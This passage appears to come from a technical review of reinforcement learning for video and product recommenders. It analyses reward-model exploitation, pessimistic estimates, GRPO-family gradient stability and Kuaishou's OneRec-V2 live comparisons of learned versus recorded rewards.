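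The mismatch is clearer in another of the team's tests, in which the recommender generated 512 candidates per request. Reinforcement learning raised the predicted view-through rate from 0.2444 to 0.2494, but the gain in watch time fell from 6.32% to 5.88%.

The drop of about 14% in videos viewed is easier to interpret, because a reward for view-through alone favours videos that people stay with, even if they then see fewer videos. Using the P-Score as the reward avoided this trade-off. On Kuaishou's main app, it raised watch time by 0.21%, App Stay Time by 0.26% and videos viewed by 0.17%, compared with the same recommender without that reward.

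### Recommendations that get worse as the reward rises

At Kuaishou, the outcome did not rise as much as the reward. In other experiments, the outcome fell. In *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to generate the title of the next product in a user's history. For each example, the model generated 16 different candidates and learned from their rewards. The team compared four rewards for this method, called ReRe, on two sets of Amazon reviews. The table shows the share of test cases in which the next product was among the policy's top ten.

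| Reward | Industrial products | Toys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the right product, 0 for any other | 17.05% | 10.86% |
| The same, with larger penalties for likelier mistakes | 17.07% | 11.25% |
| Similarity in meaning to the right product | 5.87% | 5.56% |
| Score from a conventional recommender, SASRec | 8.89% | 4.37% |

The last two rewards kept rising during training even when accuracy declined, although they give every candidate a graded score, which should provide more information than a 0 or a 1. SASRec put the right product in its top ten 10.88% of the time for industrial products and 5.81% for toys. The policies trained on its scores did worse, so its prediction errors can't be the whole explanation, and some of the loss in accuracy came from training a policy to maximise the scores.

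The comparison favours the 0-or-1 reward because that reward and the accuracy measure both check for the same product. A user might have liked some of the products counted as wrong just as much.

In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with a reward model that predicts clicks in the live ranking system of the Chinese retailer JD.com. Given one product that a user clicked on and one that they didn't, the model scores the clicked product higher about 76% of the time. The team used GRPO to train a generative recommender on about 175,000 user histories from one week, then tested it on data from the following two weeks.

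With GRPO alone, the predicted click reward for the top ten rose from 0.198 to 0.216. But the share of cases with the right product in the top ten fell from 11.01% to 10.39%, and the rate of invalid outputs rose from 0.08% to 0.89%.

When the team enlarged the training set without changing the GRPO recipe, accuracy dropped sharply as the policy increasingly exploited flaws in the reward model. One likely reason is that more histories give the policy more training against the reward model without correcting that model's errors. The team gives no figures for the drop and is still working on a robust remedy. Extending the data to cover several months also reduced accuracy in preliminary studies, which the team attributes to changes in users' interests and in the catalogue.

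Xu and colleagues also checked whether sorting the recommender's candidates by predicted reward would move the right product up the list. With 50 candidates, its average position improved from 15.8 to 15.3, but with 128 it worsened from 35.6 to 35.9. Both changes are small, but they are consistent with a wider search finding more products that the model overrates.

The proposed remedy, AdaGRPO, always trains the policy to imitate the user's recorded choice, but uses the reward model only on examples that pass two checks. First, the policy must have ranked the chosen product outside its top third. Second, the reward model must rank that product in its top third and rank five products generated for other users near the bottom. By the end of training, the policy ranked the chosen product in its top ten 11.63% of the time, compared with 11.06% when training combined imitation with the reward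 on every example. In a live test, AdaGRPO increased product page views by 0.43% over the existing system.

The evidence that these checks find the cases where the reward model helps is weaker than it looks. Among examples that passed the first check, sorting 50 candidates by reward improved the right product's average position from 30.1 to 18.7. But the check selects examples that the policy ranked badly, so even a random order would have improved the average position to about 25. The second check keeps only examples on which the reward model did well, which guarantees a further improvement. The method also works only when the right answer is known. In the team's analysis, only 12% to 13% of examples passed both checks.

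### Pessimistic lower bounds

A policy can allow for uncertainty by ranking items on a cautious estimate of their reward instead of the prediction itself. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the basic rule, which is to choose the action with the highest value of

r̂(a) − b(a)

where the penalty b(a) shrinks as the log contains more trials of that action. The penalty can come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value. For rewards between 0 and 1 and n independent trials, the average has at most a 5% chance of being too high by more than √(log 20 / 2n). That is about 12 points after 100 trials and 1.2 points after 10,000. A video with an average watch share of 62% over 100 views would therefore score about 50%, and lose to a video with 55% over 10,000 views, which would score 53.8%.

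Jeunen and Goethals apply the same principle to recommenders in *Pessimistic Decision-Making for Recommender Systems*. In their three-item example, the engineers start with a weak belief that click rates are around 25%, equivalent to having seen one click in four impressions. The penalty in the last column below is one standard deviation.

| Clicks / impressions | Raw click rate | Estimate with the prior belief | Estimate minus one standard deviation |
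|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2 | **50.0%** | 33.3% | 15.5% |
| 3 / 7 | 42.9% | **36.4%** | 22.5% |
| 33 / 93 | 35.5% | 35.1% | **30.2%** |

Each method picks a different item. The prior belief corrects the most extreme estimate but still leaves an item with seven impressions slightly ahead of one with 93, and the penalty reverses that order.

For personalised recommendations, Jeunen and Goethals use a linear reward model whose uncertainty has an exact formula. The cautious estimate is

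cᵀθ̂ₐ − α√(cᵀΣ̂ₐc)

where c describes the user's history, θ̂ₐ contains the fitted parameters for item a, Σ̂ₐ describes the uncertainty in those parameters, and α sets the degree of caution. The formula is expensive for a large catalogue. It requires one matrix inversion per item, and each matrix has as many rows and columns as there are items. With 10,000 items, that means inverting 10,000 matrices with 100 million entries each. A neural network has no such exact formula, so its engineers have to approximate the uncertainty, for example by training several models on different samples of the log and measuring how much they disagree.

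The evidence comes from a simulator of online shoppers. Each training log had about 800,000 recommendations to 10,000 users, and the old system chose items at random more often in some logs than in others. Cautious estimates significantly improved recommendations, especially with little randomness, small logs and many items. Overestimates are also most common under those conditions.

Jeunen and Goethals warn against judging the method by how well it forecasts its own results, because subtracting the same number from every prediction would also reduce disappointment without changing any recommendations.

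The main drawback of pessimism is that it holds back all unfamiliar items, including the good ones. The mathematical guarantee in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* depends on the best action's share of the log. If the old system rarely showed the best video, a pessimistic policy may never recommend it.

### Uncertainty penalties and corrected rewards

Similar penalties can apply to every step of a session. In *ROLeR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), each of the main methods under comparison fits a simulator to the log and trains a policy inside it. MBPO uses the predicted rewards unchanged, and MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. DORL adds a bonus for variety:

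r = r̂ − λ_U P_U + λ_E P_E

P_U is the largest variance predicted by any of several reward models. P_E is higher where the old system made more varied recommendations. λ_U and λ_E set the strengths of P_U and P_E, respectively.

ROLeR, the method the paper proposes, corrects the prediction itself. It replaces r̂ with the average response of the most similar users, multiplied by 1 minus their average distance from the user in question. If those users watched 80% of a video on average and their average distance is 0.1, the reward before the variety bonus is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

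The most informative test used KuaiRec, a Kuaishou dataset with responses from 1,411 users to almost all of 3,327 videos, so the researchers could look up real responses to nearly any recommendation. Simulated sessions lasted up to 30 videos but ended early if the policy repeated a category too soon. The last row shows results for a policy trained on the true rewards.

| Method | Reward per video | Videos per session | Total reward |
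|---|---|---|---|
| MBPO (predicted reward) | 0.77 | 15.6 | 12.0 |
| MOPO (uncertainty penalty) | 0.89 | 12.8 | 11.4 |
| DORL (penalty and variety bonus) | 0.77 | 26.7 | 20.5 |
| ROLeR (corrected reward) | 1.23 | 27.0 | 33.2 |
| True reward | 1.56 | 23.6 | 36.7 |

The uncertainty penalty led to better individual videos but shorter sessions, so the total reward fell. DORL's improvement came entirely from longer sessions. This fits the simulator's rule that users leave when a category repeats, and the benefit might be smaller with real users, who don't all do so.

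ROLeR chose much better videos, which suggests that correcting the rewards can help more than being cautious about them. Part of its lead came from other changes to the network, since DORL reached 24.4 with the same changes. KuaiRec is also unusually favourable, because its training log covers about 16% of all user-video pairs. On a dataset derived from KuaiRand, where the log covers only 0.7%, ROLeR's total reward was 13.5, compared with 11.9 for DORL and 14.4 for the policy trained on true rewards.

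DORL and ROLeR calculate their rewards once, before the policy starts training. In *DARLR*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed rewards amplify errors, because the policy keeps returning to overrated items and ignoring underrated ones. Their method trains a second policy to select similar but varied users for comparison. It then uses those users' predicted responses to revise the rewards and the uncertainty penalty as training continues. On KuaiRec and KuaiRand, policies trained on revised rewards learned faster and performed better than those trained on fixed rewards.

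The extra policy adds computation but no new evidence, since all the training data still comes from the same log. Part of its reward comes from the predicted response, which could lead it to choose comparison users who make an item look better than it is.

### Staying close to the logged policy

Another approach is to penalise the policy for departing from the old system's recommendations. A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy has probabilities proportional to

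π_ref(a|s) × exp( r̂(s, a) / β )

where π_ref is the old system or a model trained to imitate it. Suppose that the old system shows a video 0.1% of the time, and that the reward model predicts a watch share for it 16 points higher than for any other video. With β = 0.1, the policy would show it about 0.5% of the time. With β = 0.02, it would show it 75% of the time. The penalty limits the harm if the prediction is wrong, but holds the video back just as much if the prediction is right.

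The tests in *ROLeR* show how much limiting departures from the log can hurt performance. On KuaiRec, BCQ, CQL and CRR, which limit these departures in different ways, earned total rewards of only 2.1 to 4.2, and their sessions lasted fewer than five videos on average. They tended to recommend the same categories repeatedly, which the simulator penalises heavily.

Generative recommenders often stay close to the logged data by continuing to learn from recorded choices. OneRec omits the divergence penalty because supervised training alongside reinforcement learning keeps the model stable. At JD.com, adding imitation to GRPO raised final accuracy from 10.39% to 11.06%, about the same as before reinforcement learning. Clipping the ratio between new and old probabilities limits each update, but many small updates can still move the policy far from the logged data.

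### Refreshing the model on new exposures

A service can also let the policy recommend overrated items, record how users respond and update the reward model. Suppose the model predicts a watch share of 66% for a video whose true share is 50%, and gives its initial prediction the same weight as 100 views. The prediction will fall to about 58% after 100 real views and to about 51% after 1,000.

Jeunen and Goethals note that overestimates don't last long when a system learns immediately from its own recommendations, because the overrated items get tested. But an underrated item may never be tested, so the service still needs to show some items at random or to learn about them.

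Users get worse recommendations while the model learns. In the earlier example, after the prediction for the most overrated video was corrected, about 96 others would still have higher predictions than any familiar video. The policy would have to try many of them before it returned to the familiar ones, and each attempt would lower the expected watch share by 5 points. The process would be shorter if the model used what it learned about one video to correct its predictions for similar ones.

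How often the reward model is updated also matters. If the policy trains for a week between updates, it can find errors throughout that week without new responses correcting them. Xue and colleagues found that updating the reward model during policy training helped, but they used more comparisons from the same log, not responses to the policy's new recommendations.

### Rule-based rewards

ReRe's most successful rewards come from a rule instead of a reward model. The policy gets 1 for generating the product the user chose next and 0 for anything else, so the reward contains no prediction errors for the policy to exploit.

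The drawback is that every wrong candidate receives the same reward of zero, so the policy learns nothing from an example if all 16 candidates are wrong. Tan and colleagues partly address this by penalising each wrong candidate in proportion to 1/log(ρ + 1), where ρ is its rank when the candidates are ordered from most to least probable under the policy. The penalties for each example add up to 1, and a wrong candidate ranked first gets four times the penalty of one ranked fifteenth. Penalising confident mistakes more heavily raised a measure of ranking quality from 0.122 to 0.126 for industrial products.

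A rule like this can't reward a good product that the old system never showed the user. It protects against the reward model's errors but loses one of the model's main advantages.

### Training on users' responses instead

When the reward is the user's response to the policy's own recommendation, an overrated item can't keep earning a high reward. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar videos, the familiar ones would earn an average of 0.55 and the unfamiliar ones 0.50, whatever any model had predicted, so training would favour the familiar videos. OneRec-V2 moved to this kind of reward.

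This protection depends on fresh responses. In a fixed log, a lucky result, such as an item getting one click from two impressions, has the same effect as an error in a reward model. A policy that trains repeatedly on that log can learn to recommend the item, and no new response will correct the mistake. Systems that train on recorded rewards but choose items with a value function can also exploit errors in that function.

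The policy can exploit proxy error even when it learns from fresh user responses, because the signal itself can reward the wrong thing. For example, the scandal thumbnail described earlier gets real clicks from people who regret clicking.

Kuaishou had a similar problem with content farms, accounts that mostly repost and re-edit other people's videos. Without extra filtering, OneRec showed many more of these videos than the traditional system did. Kuaishou capped their share of recommendations and multiplied their P-Scores by a number below 1 whenever that share exceeded the cap. This reduced the videos' exposure by 9.59%, while watch time and App Stay Time stayed stable. A reward based only on those two measures would not have trained the policy to show fewer of these videos, even if the reward model had predicted both measures perfectly.

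## Keeping policy training stable

Even with a good reward, policy training can stall or suddenly make recommendations worse. Three common causes affect recorded responses and reward models differently.

| Cause | With recorded responses | With a reward model | In the training curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy rewards | Severe for clicks and rarer responses | Serious when candidates have almost equal scores | Slow, uneven progress |
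| Large policy ratios | Common with old logs, and invisible if the log lacks probabilities | Smaller if the policy keeps generating fresh candidates | A sudden fall in accuracy, often with a spike in the gradients from negative examples |
| A changing reward model | Absent, though users and the catalogue still change | Present whenever engineers retrain the model during policy training | A jump in average reward with no matching change in recommendations |

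The **policy ratio** is an item's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older policy that chose it. It is the same quantity as the importance weight, but here the older policy is often a copy of the same network from a few hundred training steps earlier.

### Group-relative advantages

Netflix and JD.com both tried Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a method from language-model training. For each user, the policy generates a group of candidates, and a reward model or a rule scores them all. In *MiniOneRec* (2025), an open-source framework for generative recommenders, the advantage of a candidate with reward r is

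A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four videos get rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the first two videos more likely and the last two less likely. The group's mean acts as a baseline, so GRPO doesn't need a value function.

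A fitted reward model removes much of the noise in individual responses, but dividing by σ can magnify the rest. If the four rewards were 0.603, 0.601, 0.599 and 0.597, the advantages would be the same as for four evenly spaced rewards much further apart, although differences of 0.002 are probably smaller than the model's errors. Xu and colleagues point out that rewards cluster like this when the policy already ranks the user's actual choice near the top, which is one reason their method uses only imitation on such examples.

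Rewards that are almost always zero can also stall or destabilise training. *SAPO* (2026) reports GRPO training runs on three recommendation datasets, with a reward for generating exactly the right item. The average reward typically rose early, then levelled off or became unstable as the policy moved further from its starting point.

Users respond only to what they saw, so a log rarely contains a group of scored recommendations for the same moment. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* sets the advantages for recorded responses directly to +1, −1 or 0, without normalising them. The team considers its criteria for good and bad examples strict enough already and expects normalisation to make training less consistent.

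### Unlikely negative examples

GRPO multiplies each advantage by the policy ratio ρ and limits the result by maximising

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end. With ε = 0.2, an item with a positive advantage stops affecting training once its ratio exceeds 1.2. An item with a negative advantage (a negative example) stops affecting it once the ratio falls below 0.8.

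Nothing limits the update from a negative example if its probability ratio rises. Suppose a video had a probability of 0.02% when the policy generated it, and training on similar videos has since raised this to 1%. The ratio is now 50, so the update from this one negative example is multiplied by 50.

*OneRec Technical Report* describes a remedy called Early Clipped GRPO (ECPO). At Kuaishou, a separate copy of the policy generates the candidates and receives new parameters every 1,000 training steps, which gives the ratios time to drift. ECPO replaces the older probability in the ratio with

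π′_old = max( π_old, π / (1 + ε + δ) )

The team set δ to 0.1. If ε is 0.2, the ratio can't exceed 1.3, so the video in the example gets a weight of 1.3 instead of 50. Training still makes the video less likely, whereas some other methods discard negative examples with very large ratios.

But a negative example can be a problem even when its ratio is 1. Training treats π_old as a constant, so if π_old equals the current probability p, the gradient of the ratio is

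∇p / p

At p = 0.01, this multiplies ∇p by 100. For a positive example that makes sense, because an unlikely item has plenty of room to become more likely. An unlikely negative example has almost no room to become less likely, yet it gets the same factor of 100. The cross-entropy loss (the log loss often used for clicks) treats it very differently. For a negative example that loss is −log(1 − p), and its gradient is

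∇p / (1 − p)

which multiplies ∇p by only about 1.01.

The factor of 100 is easy to misread, though. A network outputs a raw score for each item, called a logit, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. When an item is unlikely, changing its logit barely changes p, because the derivative of p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p). Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, therefore compare gradients with respect to the logits. In the example these are

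(1/p) × p(1 − p) = 1 − p = 0.99 for the ratio

(1/(1 − p)) × p(1 − p) = p = 0.01 for cross-entropy

At a ratio of 1, the ratio's gradient is still 99 times as large as the other gradient. It doesn't explode, but it doesn't shrink either, so training keeps pushing down, at almost full strength, an item that the policy already hardly ever recommends.

### Logs with unknown probabilities

This matters most for the recorded responses in OneRec-V2, where the negative examples are mainly dislikes. Many of the disliked videos came from Kuaishou's traditional recommender, a complicated pipeline whose probabilities the team can't calculate. The team uses the current policy's probability instead, so the ratio is always 1. Neither clipping nor ECPO's cap ever takes effect, but the gradient is still ∇p/p.

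Setting the ratio to 1 also removes the correction for exposure bias. Matveev and colleagues kept part of that correction by estimating the missing probabilities.

The ratios are also 1 when a policy generates its own candidates and uses each group for a single update. In this case, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, ECPO and several other variants of GRPO produce the same policy gradient as GRPO.

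OneRec-V2's solution is Gradient-Bounded Policy Optimisation (GBPO). It removes the clipping and changes the denominator of the ratio:

π / max(π_old, π) if A ≥ 0

π / max(π_old, 1 − π) if A < 0

Training treats both denominators as constants. For a negative example with a probability of 1%, the second expression is at most 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01, whatever π_old is. The table shows how strongly each method pushes down the logit of an item with A = −1, assuming ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1.

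| Method | Probability 50%, ratio 1 | Probability 1%, ratio 1 | Probability 1%, ratio 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.50 | 0.99 | 49.5 |
| ECPO | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.29 |
| GBPO | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

ECPO handles only the large ratio, while GBPO also handles the unlikely item with a ratio of 1. No live test in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* isolates the effect of switching from ECPO to GBPO, so the evidence for the switch comes mainly from the calculation above and the team's plots of steadier gradients.

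### Tests of GBPO on public data

Zheng and colleagues tested GBPO on Amazon reviews of beauty products, toys and sports goods, and on reviews from the games store Steam. Several of the researchers work at Kuaishou, so this is not an independent replication. They compared GBPO with five other methods based on the policy ratio, including GRPO. A ranking model scored 32 candidates per user, and the top five received a reward of 1 and the rest 0.

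The team counted a run as collapsed if the share of users whose next item was in the top ten fell more than two percentage points below its previous best. Each method had three runs per setting. None of the 21 GBPO runs collapsed, compared with 88 of the 105 runs of the other methods. The accuracy results were less clear. The table shows the average share of test cases with the right item in the top ten, using the best checkpoint from each run. TIGER generates identifiers token by token, while HSTU predicts items directly.

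| Recommender and dataset | Before reinforcement learning | Best other method | GBPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER, Beauty | 6.82% | 7.61% | 7.75% |
| TIGER, Toys | 5.83% | 7.15% | 7.71% |
| TIGER, Sports | 3.91% | 4.44% | 4.78% |
| TIGER, Steam | 7.59% | 9.08% | 9.01% |
| HSTU, Beauty | 6.17% | 7.84% | 7.38% |
| HSTU, Toys | 5.39% | 7.60% | 7.05% |
| HSTU, Sports | 3.01% | 4.57% | 4.46% |

For the methods that collapsed, these figures come from before the collapse. A team that monitors accuracy and stops training before a collapse could therefore do about as well without GBPO, at least on some datasets. Simply training TIGER to imitate the ranking model's scores also matched GBPO in a smaller comparison with one run per dataset, where each method was ahead on six of twelve measures.

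The training curves support the explanation that negative examples cause the collapse. Gradients from negative examples spiked in size relative to those from positive examples at the point where accuracy dropped sharply. One method, GPPO, collapsed within the first epoch (one pass through the training data) unless the team multiplied its negative gradients by 0.01. The main accuracy comparison used a high learning rate, which makes collapse more likely, but GRPO and two similar methods also collapsed when the learning rate was twenty times lower.

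The study didn't test GBPO in the case where Kuaishou most needed it. The policy generated all its own candidates, so their probabilities were known, and the rewards came from a frozen model instead of users. The team didn't test ECPO either. Its main TIGER experiments applied the bound to whole identifiers, which gives weaker protection than applying it to each token. For a token with a probability of 1% in a three-token identifier, the limit on the gradient is about 27 times as high as with a per-token bound. Zheng and colleagues add that GBPO can't correct a biased reward model or prevent reward hacking, and that they tested only offline accuracy.

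### The squeezing effect and the format reward

Lowering the probability of an unlikely item also changes the probabilities of all the others, because they have to add up to 1. A softmax update raises every other item's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely item gains the most.

Suppose four videos have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and the last is a negative example. After one update with a step size of 1, the probabilities are 80.3%, 13.9%, 5.6% and 0.2%. The negative example loses less than one percentage point, but the second and third videos together lose more than nine, all of which go to the first. After two more updates, the first video has 95% and the second less than 4%.

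*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that this squeezing effect gets stronger as the negative example becomes less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced it in logistic regression, a far simpler model than a language model. *SPS* (2026) describes it in language models trained with GRPO, where it reduces the variety of their answers.

In a generative recommender, squeezing can also lead the policy to generate identifiers that match no video. OneRec identifies each video by three tokens, each with 8,192 possible values. That allows about 550 billion combinations for a catalogue of billions of videos, so most combinations are invalid. Before reinforcement learning, the policy has learned to give valid tokens higher probabilities than invalid ones. Squeezing can push the probabilities of less likely valid tokens down to the level of invalid ones, so the policy no longer reliably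 favours valid tokens. After training with ECPO, fewer than half of the identifiers OneRec generated matched a real video.

The team added a format reward. They selected five of the 128 generated identifiers and gave each valid one an advantage of 1. They ignored the invalid ones because penalising them would have caused more squeezing.

How those five were chosen made a large difference. When the team took the five most probable identifiers, all five were soon valid, but the valid share of all 128 rose and then fell because the policy had learned to produce valid output only at the top of its list. With five chosen at random, the valid share of all 128 rose steadily to 95%. In live tests, the format reward also increased App Stay Time by 0.13% and watch time by 0.30%.

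Another solution is to allow only tokens that can lead to a real item, as *MiniOneRec* does when it searches for candidates. This guarantees valid identifiers, but probability can still concentrate on a few of them.

All of this applies to both learned and observed preference rewards, because a below-average prediction from a reward model and a recorded dislike both produce a negative advantage, which has the same effect through the softmax function. GBPO should reduce squeezing because it makes only small updates to unlikely items, but OneRec-V2 doesn't report how many of its identifiers were valid.

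Negative advantages can also harm a policy when there is no reward model and there are no invalid identifiers. Chen and colleagues, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the travel company Trip.com, rewarded a policy for generating the product that each user chose next. On a dataset of office products, GRPO raised the share of cases with the right product in the top ten from 16.0% to 16.4%, but lowered the share with it in the top 500 from 52.8% to 47.7%. The drop in the top 500 is a serious loss for a system that passes hundreds of candidates to a separate ranking model.

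When the team removed the negative advantages, both the loss and the improvement at the top disappeared. With only negative advantages, the top-500 figure fell by 19 to 21 points on the two datasets tested. Squeezing alone can't explain this, because concentrating probability on the top items doesn't change their order. The team argues that GRPO penalises plausible products that similar users went on to choose, and the network carries the penalty over to those users. Adding a term that preserved the original order of 16 products outside each generated group recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points lost.

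### When the reward model changes

Retraining the reward model during policy training can correct errors that the policy has begun to exploit, but it also changes the rewards for identical recommendations. Some of these changes are harmless under GRPO. If a new version adds 0.05 to every score, or doubles all the differences between scores, the advantages stay the same as long as the same version scores the whole group.

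A change in the order of the rewards is more disruptive. If the four rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3, the first video's advantage falls from 1.34 to −0.45, and training starts to undo its earlier updates. Fixed thresholds are sensitive even to uniform changes. With Google's cut-off for predicted satisfaction, adding 0.05 to every prediction would give rewards to some videos that previously received none. However, Google's delayed start avoided the least stable period.

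Average rewards can also move because the incoming data changes. *OneRec Technical Report* warns that its reward measures vary from one period to another, so the team only compares versions over the same period. For what appears to be the same trained policy, with identical live results, the report gives a predicted view-through rate of 0.2387 in one comparison and 0.2303 in another. The difference is more than half the gain that the first comparison attributes to reinforcement learning.

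Logged responses don't change, but the reward curve can still be uninformative. OneRec-V2 measures success relative to the rest of the batch, so its average reward would stay almost flat even if every recommendation improved.

A team can separate the effects of changes in the reward model and the policy by scoring a fixed set of old recommendations with each new version of the model. Suppose the old model gave this set an average of 0.50 and the new one gives it 0.54. If the policy's latest recommendations for the same users average 0.55 under the new model, only 0.01 of the apparent 0.05 improvement comes from the policy.

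## A live comparison of the two rewards at Kuaishou

In August 2025, Kuaishou published a rare live comparison of a learned reward with recorded responses. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* describes three versions of a generative recommender, one trained on a reward model's scores, one on users' responses and one on both. The team tested each version against the previous recommender, OneRec-V1, on the main Kuaishou app and on Kuaishou Lite.

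### What each version trained on

The reward-model version kept OneRec-V1's method. For 1% of users, the policy generated videos and the reward model gave each one a P-Score, which combines several predicted responses into one number. The reward model could score these videos without users seeing them.

The feedback version trained on videos that users had seen, whether OneRec or Kuaishou's traditional recommender had picked them. It used the rule based on play time adjusted for video length, which gives a reward of +1 for the top quarter of the batch, −1 for a dislike and 0 for everything else.

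The two methods can produce similar numbers of rewards. Kuaishou shows about five videos per request, so 100 requests from 100 users produce about 500 recorded responses. If one of those users is in the 1% sample, OneRec-V1's method generates and scores 512 videos for that user. User feedback therefore covers about a hundred times as many users, but only about five videos for each instead of 512.

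The combined version used both sets of examples but kept them separate, so it never mixed a prediction and a response for the same video. Each of the three versions had 0.5 billion parameters and a new architecture that needs far less computation than OneRec-V1's. The table shows changes relative to OneRec-V1.

| Measure | Kuaishou, reward model | Kuaishou, feedback | Kuaishou, both | Lite, reward model | Lite, feedback | Lite, both |
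|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App Stay Time | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% | +0.163% | +0.213% | +0.207% |
| Watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% | +0.503% | +0.172% | −0.398% |
| Videos viewed | +0.505% | +0.647% | +0.647% | +0.457% | +0.056% | +0.083% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% | +7.8% | +4.0% | +6.3% |
| Follows | +7.3% | +2.0% | +8.5% | +12.2% | +4.4% | +11.7% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% | +11.3% | +4.0% | +7.0% |

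The team concludes that the reward model favours interactions such as comments, while the feedback reward favours time in the app. It attributes this difference to the P-Score merging many objectives and the feedback reward depending mainly on play time. This explains the interaction results well but the watch-time results less well, because on Lite the version rewarded for long plays gained only a third as much watch time as the reward-model version.

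The team also says that combining the two rewards has little downside and gives a better balance. That is true of App Stay Time, but watch time barely rose on Kuaishou and fell on Lite. People may have spent more time reading and writing comments, which counts as time in the app but not necessarily as watching. The team didn't test this explanation.

### How much of the difference is noise

The feedback version led the reward-model version in App Stay Time by 0.03 percentage points on Kuaishou and 0.05 on Lite. Both gaps are well below the 0.1% that the OneRec-V1 report treats as significant. *PROMISE* (2026) shows how large the uncertainty can be in a one-week Kuaishou experiment. With 5% of users in each group, or about 20 million people, it measured total time in the app to within about 0.08 points on Kuaishou and 0.10 on Lite, at 95% confidence.

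The OneRec-V2 report also includes an unplanned repeat of the feedback version, which it says had the same settings as a version in a separate test, described below. App Stay Time rose by 0.227% on Kuaishou and 0.353% on Lite in that test, compared with 0.299% and 0.213% in the test of the two rewards. Results for the same settings therefore differed by 0.07 and 0.14 percentage points, more than the gaps between the two rewards. The tests may have covered different weeks or users, or the two trained copies may have differed.

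The reward model's lead in interactions is more convincing. It beat both runs of the feedback version on likes, follows, comments, saves and shares, on both apps. The size of the lead is uncertain, though. For comments on Kuaishou, it was 14.5 points over one run and 9.1 over the other.

The increase in comments also shows that the policy wasn't merely exploiting errors in the reward model. The P-Score rewards predicted interactions, and real users did interact more. But people also comment to argue, so the extra comments may not mean users liked the videos more.

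### Why the test doesn't isolate the choice of reward

Even a large, certain difference between the versions wouldn't show whether learned or recorded rewards are better, because the versions were rewarded for different things and learned from different videos. They probably also used different training methods, since the feedback version used GBPO and the reward-model version seems to have kept OneRec-V1's ECPO.

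The choice of signals in a reward can matter even when they all come from users. *HGenPush* (2026) compared two versions in Kuaishou's push notifications, one that learned only from clicks and one that also used what people did after clicking. The second version increased the complete-play rate by 0.90% and the like rate by 0.75%.

The OneRec-V2 test also had no version that used the new architecture without reinforcement learning. The team credits the new architecture for the reward-model version's gain over OneRec-V1. The feedback version had the same architecture, so most of its 0.299% gain may also come from the architecture. The results therefore don't show how much either reward contributed.

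### Learning from the policy's own recommendations

The separate test is easier to interpret because it compared two policies with the same feedback reward and about the same number of training examples. One learned only from videos chosen by the traditional recommender, while the other also learned from videos chosen by OneRec, which by then handled 25% of Kuaishou's traffic.

| Measure | Kuaishou, without OneRec's videos | Kuaishou, with them | Lite, without OneRec's videos | Lite, with them |
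|---|---|---|---|---|
| App Stay Time | +0.165% | +0.227% | +0.159% | +0.353% |
| Watch time | +1.054% | +0.648% | +0.396% | +0.104% |
| Videos viewed | −0.901% | +0.716% | −2.231% | +0.575% |
| Likes | −0.19% | +2.90% | −0.53% | +4.96% |
| Comments | −4.98% | +6.39% | −4.86% | +5.07% |

Adding OneRec's videos turned a fall in comments into a rise on both apps. Every other kind of interaction improved too, but watch time rose less on both apps.

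Exposure bias is a likely reason. The traditional recommender's log has few user responses to videos that the recommender seldom shows, so the log can't correct a policy that overrates those videos, but responses to OneRec's own recommendations can.

Some of the responses are to videos chosen by other versions of OneRec, and the report doesn't give the tested policy's share. The training calculation also differs, because Kuaishou knows how likely OneRec was to choose each video but doesn't know this for the traditional recommender. Still, the result suggests that a team should collect responses to its new recommender before deciding that recorded feedback works poorly.

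On Kuaishou, changing the source of the videos changed comments by 11.4 points even though the reward stayed the same. The reward-model version trained only on candidates that the policy had generated, so some of its lead in comments may come from those candidates rather than from the reward model's scores.

### Why Kuaishou launched the feedback version

Kuaishou launched a version that used only feedback, which the team said it did to reduce the system's complexity. Training on recorded responses does not require generating and scoring extra candidates. OneRec was also serving a large enough share of traffic to collect plenty of responses to its recommendations. If App Stay Time was the main goal, the three-way comparison gave little reason to accept the added complexity of a reward model, though a team that valued comments or follows might have chosen differently.

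The launched model had 1 billion parameters and used a much longer user history than the test versions. Its gains in App Stay Time, 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Lite, are therefore weak evidence of the reward's effect. The team also ran a smaller test in which every request went to the new model. Interactions rose by 9.6% to 31.0% across the two apps, but views of newly uploaded videos fell by 44.7% on Kuaishou and 36.7% on Lite. A video that nobody has seen has no recorded responses to reward, which may have contributed to the drop, but the test doesn't separate this from the other changes.

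A reward model can still be useful after training, to choose which generated videos to show users. *OneRec Technical Report* compared OneRec-V1, with and without this selection, against Kuaishou's traditional recommender. Without selection, OneRec-V1 increased App Stay Time on Kuaishou by 0.01% and reduced comments by 1.56%. With selection, it increased App Stay Time by 0.54% and comments by 5.27%. The 0.53-percentage-point difference in App Stay Time is far larger than the gaps between the three rewards on that metric.

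### Shopping search at Kuaishou

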